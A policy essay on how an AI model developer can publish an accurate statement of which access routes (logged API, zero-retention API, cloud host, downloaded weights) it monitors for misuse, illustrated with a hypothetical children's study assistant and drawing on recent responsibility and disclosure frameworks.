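A developer can easily assign responsibility to the customer for any use it would rather not monitor. Several recent proposals offer fairer ways to divide responsibility. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would make developers responsible for tasks where they have enough information or ability to act, or much more of it than others in the supply chain. Companies further down the chain would assess risks in their own setting and report serious incidents to the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, but would leave the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software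 suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who lacked practical control.

By these criteria, the maker of a children's study assistant should check whether a story suits an eight-year-old, because it knows who its users are and Alder doesn't. Alder should look for people who spread questions about building a weapon across several companies' products, because none of those companies could see all the questions.

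The most detailed proposal is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS. The framework's main principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each activity. It illustrates this with an attack that tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it, the cloud platform for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application's builder for filters and access controls. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach.

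CoSAI's tables are less clear than its principle. Many entries are marked "shared", and one makes the model's developer accountable for content filtering that the organisation using the product carries out. If that applied to a model on a cloud host, Alder would be accountable for filtering it cannot observe. CoSAI is much clearer that customers who run a model on rented machines "must implement all guardrails and monitoring". It leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, so naming a responsible company doesn't determine who must compensate an injured child.

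A monitoring statement should name one company for each check on each route. Like Alder's wording, it should also disclose whether the developer verifies that the company does the check.

### A study assistant with four routes

Suppose a firm called Brightdesk sells Quillo, a study assistant for children that runs entirely on models from a developer called Alder. Pupils aged 13 and over use it through Alder's API with ordinary logging. Accounts for younger children use the same API with zero data retention. Schools use a version on a cloud host because their contracts require it. A tablet version for homes without internet access runs a downloaded Alder model.

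| Field | API with logs | API with zero data retention | Cloud host | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Alder monitor this route? | Yes, every request | Yes, each request separately | No; the host runs its own checks | No |
| Harms looked for | Sexual content involving minors, self-harm, weapons, cyberattacks | The same | The host looks for child sexual abuse material | None |
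| Review | Software; Alder's staff read some flagged conversations | Software only | The host's software; its staff read apparent abuse material | None |
| What Alder sees of the child | Text, and a code for each account | The same, but only while processing a request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Usual response | Block the answer, warn or suspend Brightdesk; call the police if a life is in immediate danger | Block the answer, warn or suspend Brightdesk | The host may suspend Brightdesk and reports abuse material | Alder can ask Brightdesk to fix a problem but cannot withdraw the model |
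| Not monitored by Alder | Wrong answers, bullying, stories unsuitable for the child's age | The same, plus patterns across conversations | Everything | Everything |
| Who is responsible for those gaps | Brightdesk | Brightdesk | The host for abuse material; Brightdesk for the rest | Brightdesk |
| How a parent reports harm | Brightdesk's report button or Alder's form | The same, with a copy of the conversation | The same; Alder forwards the report to the host | The same, with a copy from the tablet |
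| Evidence for version 7 | Assessor's test, October 2026 | Assessor's test of the software's results | The host's written confirmation, September 2026 | Assessor's test that the tablet sends Alder no data |

Brightdesk would learn from Alder's statement that the youngest children have the best privacy on the API, but that Alder's software will not connect one child's hints at self-harm if they are spread over several days. Brightdesk would need to look for such patterns itself, or ask Alder for a system that can find them without Alder's staff reading the conversations.

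Suppose Brightdesk responds by running its own filter on every version and having its staff read what the filter flags online. It could then print two sentences on the box:

> When Quillo is online, software checks your child's conversations and staff may read some of them later. When it is offline, nobody sees them unless you send a report. If Quillo says something worrying, you can press Report or call Brightdesk, which is responsible for Quillo. Alder made the AI model but has not tested this product.

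The first sentence is useful to parents whether or not they want someone to be watching. It is true of the school version only because Brightdesk added its own checks, so Alder could not have written it. Before printing the box, Brightdesk should show the sentences to a few dozen parents and ask who would notice if Quillo encouraged a child to hurt herself. If many answer "Alder", Brightdesk needs to rewrite the sentences.

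### Reaching people who never visit the developer's website

Most of Quillo's buyers will never look at Alder's website, so Alder has to make its customers pass the information on. OpenAI already requires something similar of customers who use its Prompt-to-Voice feature. They must disclose that AI generated the speech, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must require their own users to follow the same rules. Alder could require integrators to tell users who checks the product and how to report harm. It should also make integrators impose that duty on any company that resells their work.

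Alder could add a rule about its name: "If you name Alder on a product or in an advertisement, you must state beside the name whether Alder monitors the product." Parents would then see this information where they are most likely to draw the wrong conclusion. An integrator could avoid the rule by not mentioning Alder. Its customers would then have less reason to rely on Alder, but they would still need to know how to report harm, so every integrator should have to tell them.

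A machine-readable label would let software check the statement. It could be a short file that lists the route, the company that monitors it, the version of the statement and an expiry date. An online shop could automatically flag a children's product whose label had expired. If Alder sent the label with each API reply, Brightdesk's software could detect a change the same day. Alder would need to sign its labels digitally, because otherwise a company it had banned could forge one.

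A label for a downloaded model should apply to one exact set of files, because someone may alter the files. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the host Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents, which would make such a label possible.

On a site such as Hugging Face, the notice belongs at the top of the model card: "Alder cannot see how anyone uses this copy. If you build it into a product, nobody monitors that product unless you arrange it." Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with a tick box for no monitoring, which could carry the same information. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that restrictions on use do not reliably survive when people upload modified versions, and a notice could disappear in the same way. A line beside the developer's copyright notice might last longer,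 since permissive licences usually require people to keep copyright notices.

To enforce these rules, Alder would have to check its customers' packaging and advertisements occasionally, which is easier than reading children's conversations.

### How much detail to publish

Alder should publish which access routes it monitors and which categories of harm it checks for, but keep its detectors and thresholds private. A statement such as "We check API requests for encouragement of self-harm" helps Brightdesk decide whether to add a filter. Publishing that Alder flags a conversation after three messages that score above 0.8 would mostly help someone who wants to stay just below the limit.

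In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar division for models that developers use internally. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside assessors would get the sensitive details. They also identify four disclosures that they expect to be valuable with little burden or risk. One is which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond. This suggests that Alder could safely publish the same information about its customers' use.

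### Existing documents that could carry it

| Document | What it would contribute | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card, a developer's report on a model and its safety tests | Links the statement to a particular model | Appears when a model is released, while monitoring can change at any time |
| Transparency report | Appears regularly and gives figures for bans and reports | Describes a past period and may not separate the routes |
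| Shared-responsibility table | Shows who does which job for each type of service | Addresses customers' technical staff, not parents or bystanders |
| Independent auditor's report | Shows that somebody outside the company tested the claims | Often confidential, and the auditor may disclaim responsibility to outsiders |

Shared-responsibility tables come from cloud security, where customers often assumed that the cloud company was protecting something they had to protect themselves. Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers, which are the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use that application. A customer has the fewest responsibilities when it buys a finished product such as Copilot and the most when it builds its own model. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* counts the oversight a customer puts in place as part of the usage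 layer. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework, also matches companies with documents they can use to account for their part, such as a model card for the developer and application logs for the integrator.

A table like this is the best starting point for a monitoring statement because it separates the routes. To be useful to a parent, it would also need to list the harms, the limits of the review and a way to complain.

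The statement should have its own page, with links to it from the other documents. Charnock and colleagues faced the same choice for internal models and preferred regular reports to system cards, because the risks continue between releases. Developers disclose little of this information anywhere. In Wan and colleagues' transparency index, companies averaged 43% for disclosures about monitoring after release and 25% for those about usage.

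### Keeping the statement true

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine developers and seven hosts to see whether outsiders could tell when an AI service had changed. Eight developers published release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety, and only two offered a machine-readable list of changes. None tied its content policy to a specific model version. One researcher did all the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. Still, a developer could weaken a classifier without changing the model's name, and integrators might never find out.

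Hosts can also filter and retire models differently from the developer. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while AWS listed it until September, 143 days later. A monitoring statement covering only the models on Anthropic's API would have left out anyone still using Claude 3 Haiku through AWS.

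Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log any change to classifiers, routing and similar components within a fixed period. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues suggest a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Alder could combine the two ideas by reviewing its statement every 90 days, even if it thought nothing had changed, and publishing a new version before any planned reduction in monitoring took effect. Old versions should stay online so that someone investigating an injury can see what Alder told people at the time.

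One named employee should be responsible for the statement and have the authority to delay a product launch that would make it false. An outside assessor should test the statement at least once a year by sending test messages through each monitored route and checking whether the software flags them. For unmonitored routes, the assessor can ask the host what it checks and confirm that Alder receives no data. CoSAI lists evidence that companies can ask for, including logs, test results and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period. An ordinary SOC 2 report might cover only data security, so Alder would have to ask the accountant to include its monitoring.

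Other researchers should also be able to test the claims, but six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that restricted or could discourage benchmarking. A researcher who sends forbidden requests to see whether Alder notices could also lose their account. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith benchmarking. Even without a new law, Alder can promise in its terms not to punish researchers who follow a published testing procedure.

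Sometimes coverage changes before anyone can rewrite the page. Suppose a faulty update stops Alder's self-harm classifier on the zero-retention route. The statement is now false, and Brightdesk is relying on it for its youngest users. Alder should tell affected customers within a day, so that Brightdesk can tighten its own filter or temporarily close those users' accounts. The message should name the route and the category of harm, but not explain the fault. On the public page, Alder should mark the entry "Under review: do not rely on this", and publish an explanation once it has fixed the problem. These notices would give abusers a hint, but if Alder knowingly left the false statement up, Brightdesk would keep relying on a check that had stopped running.
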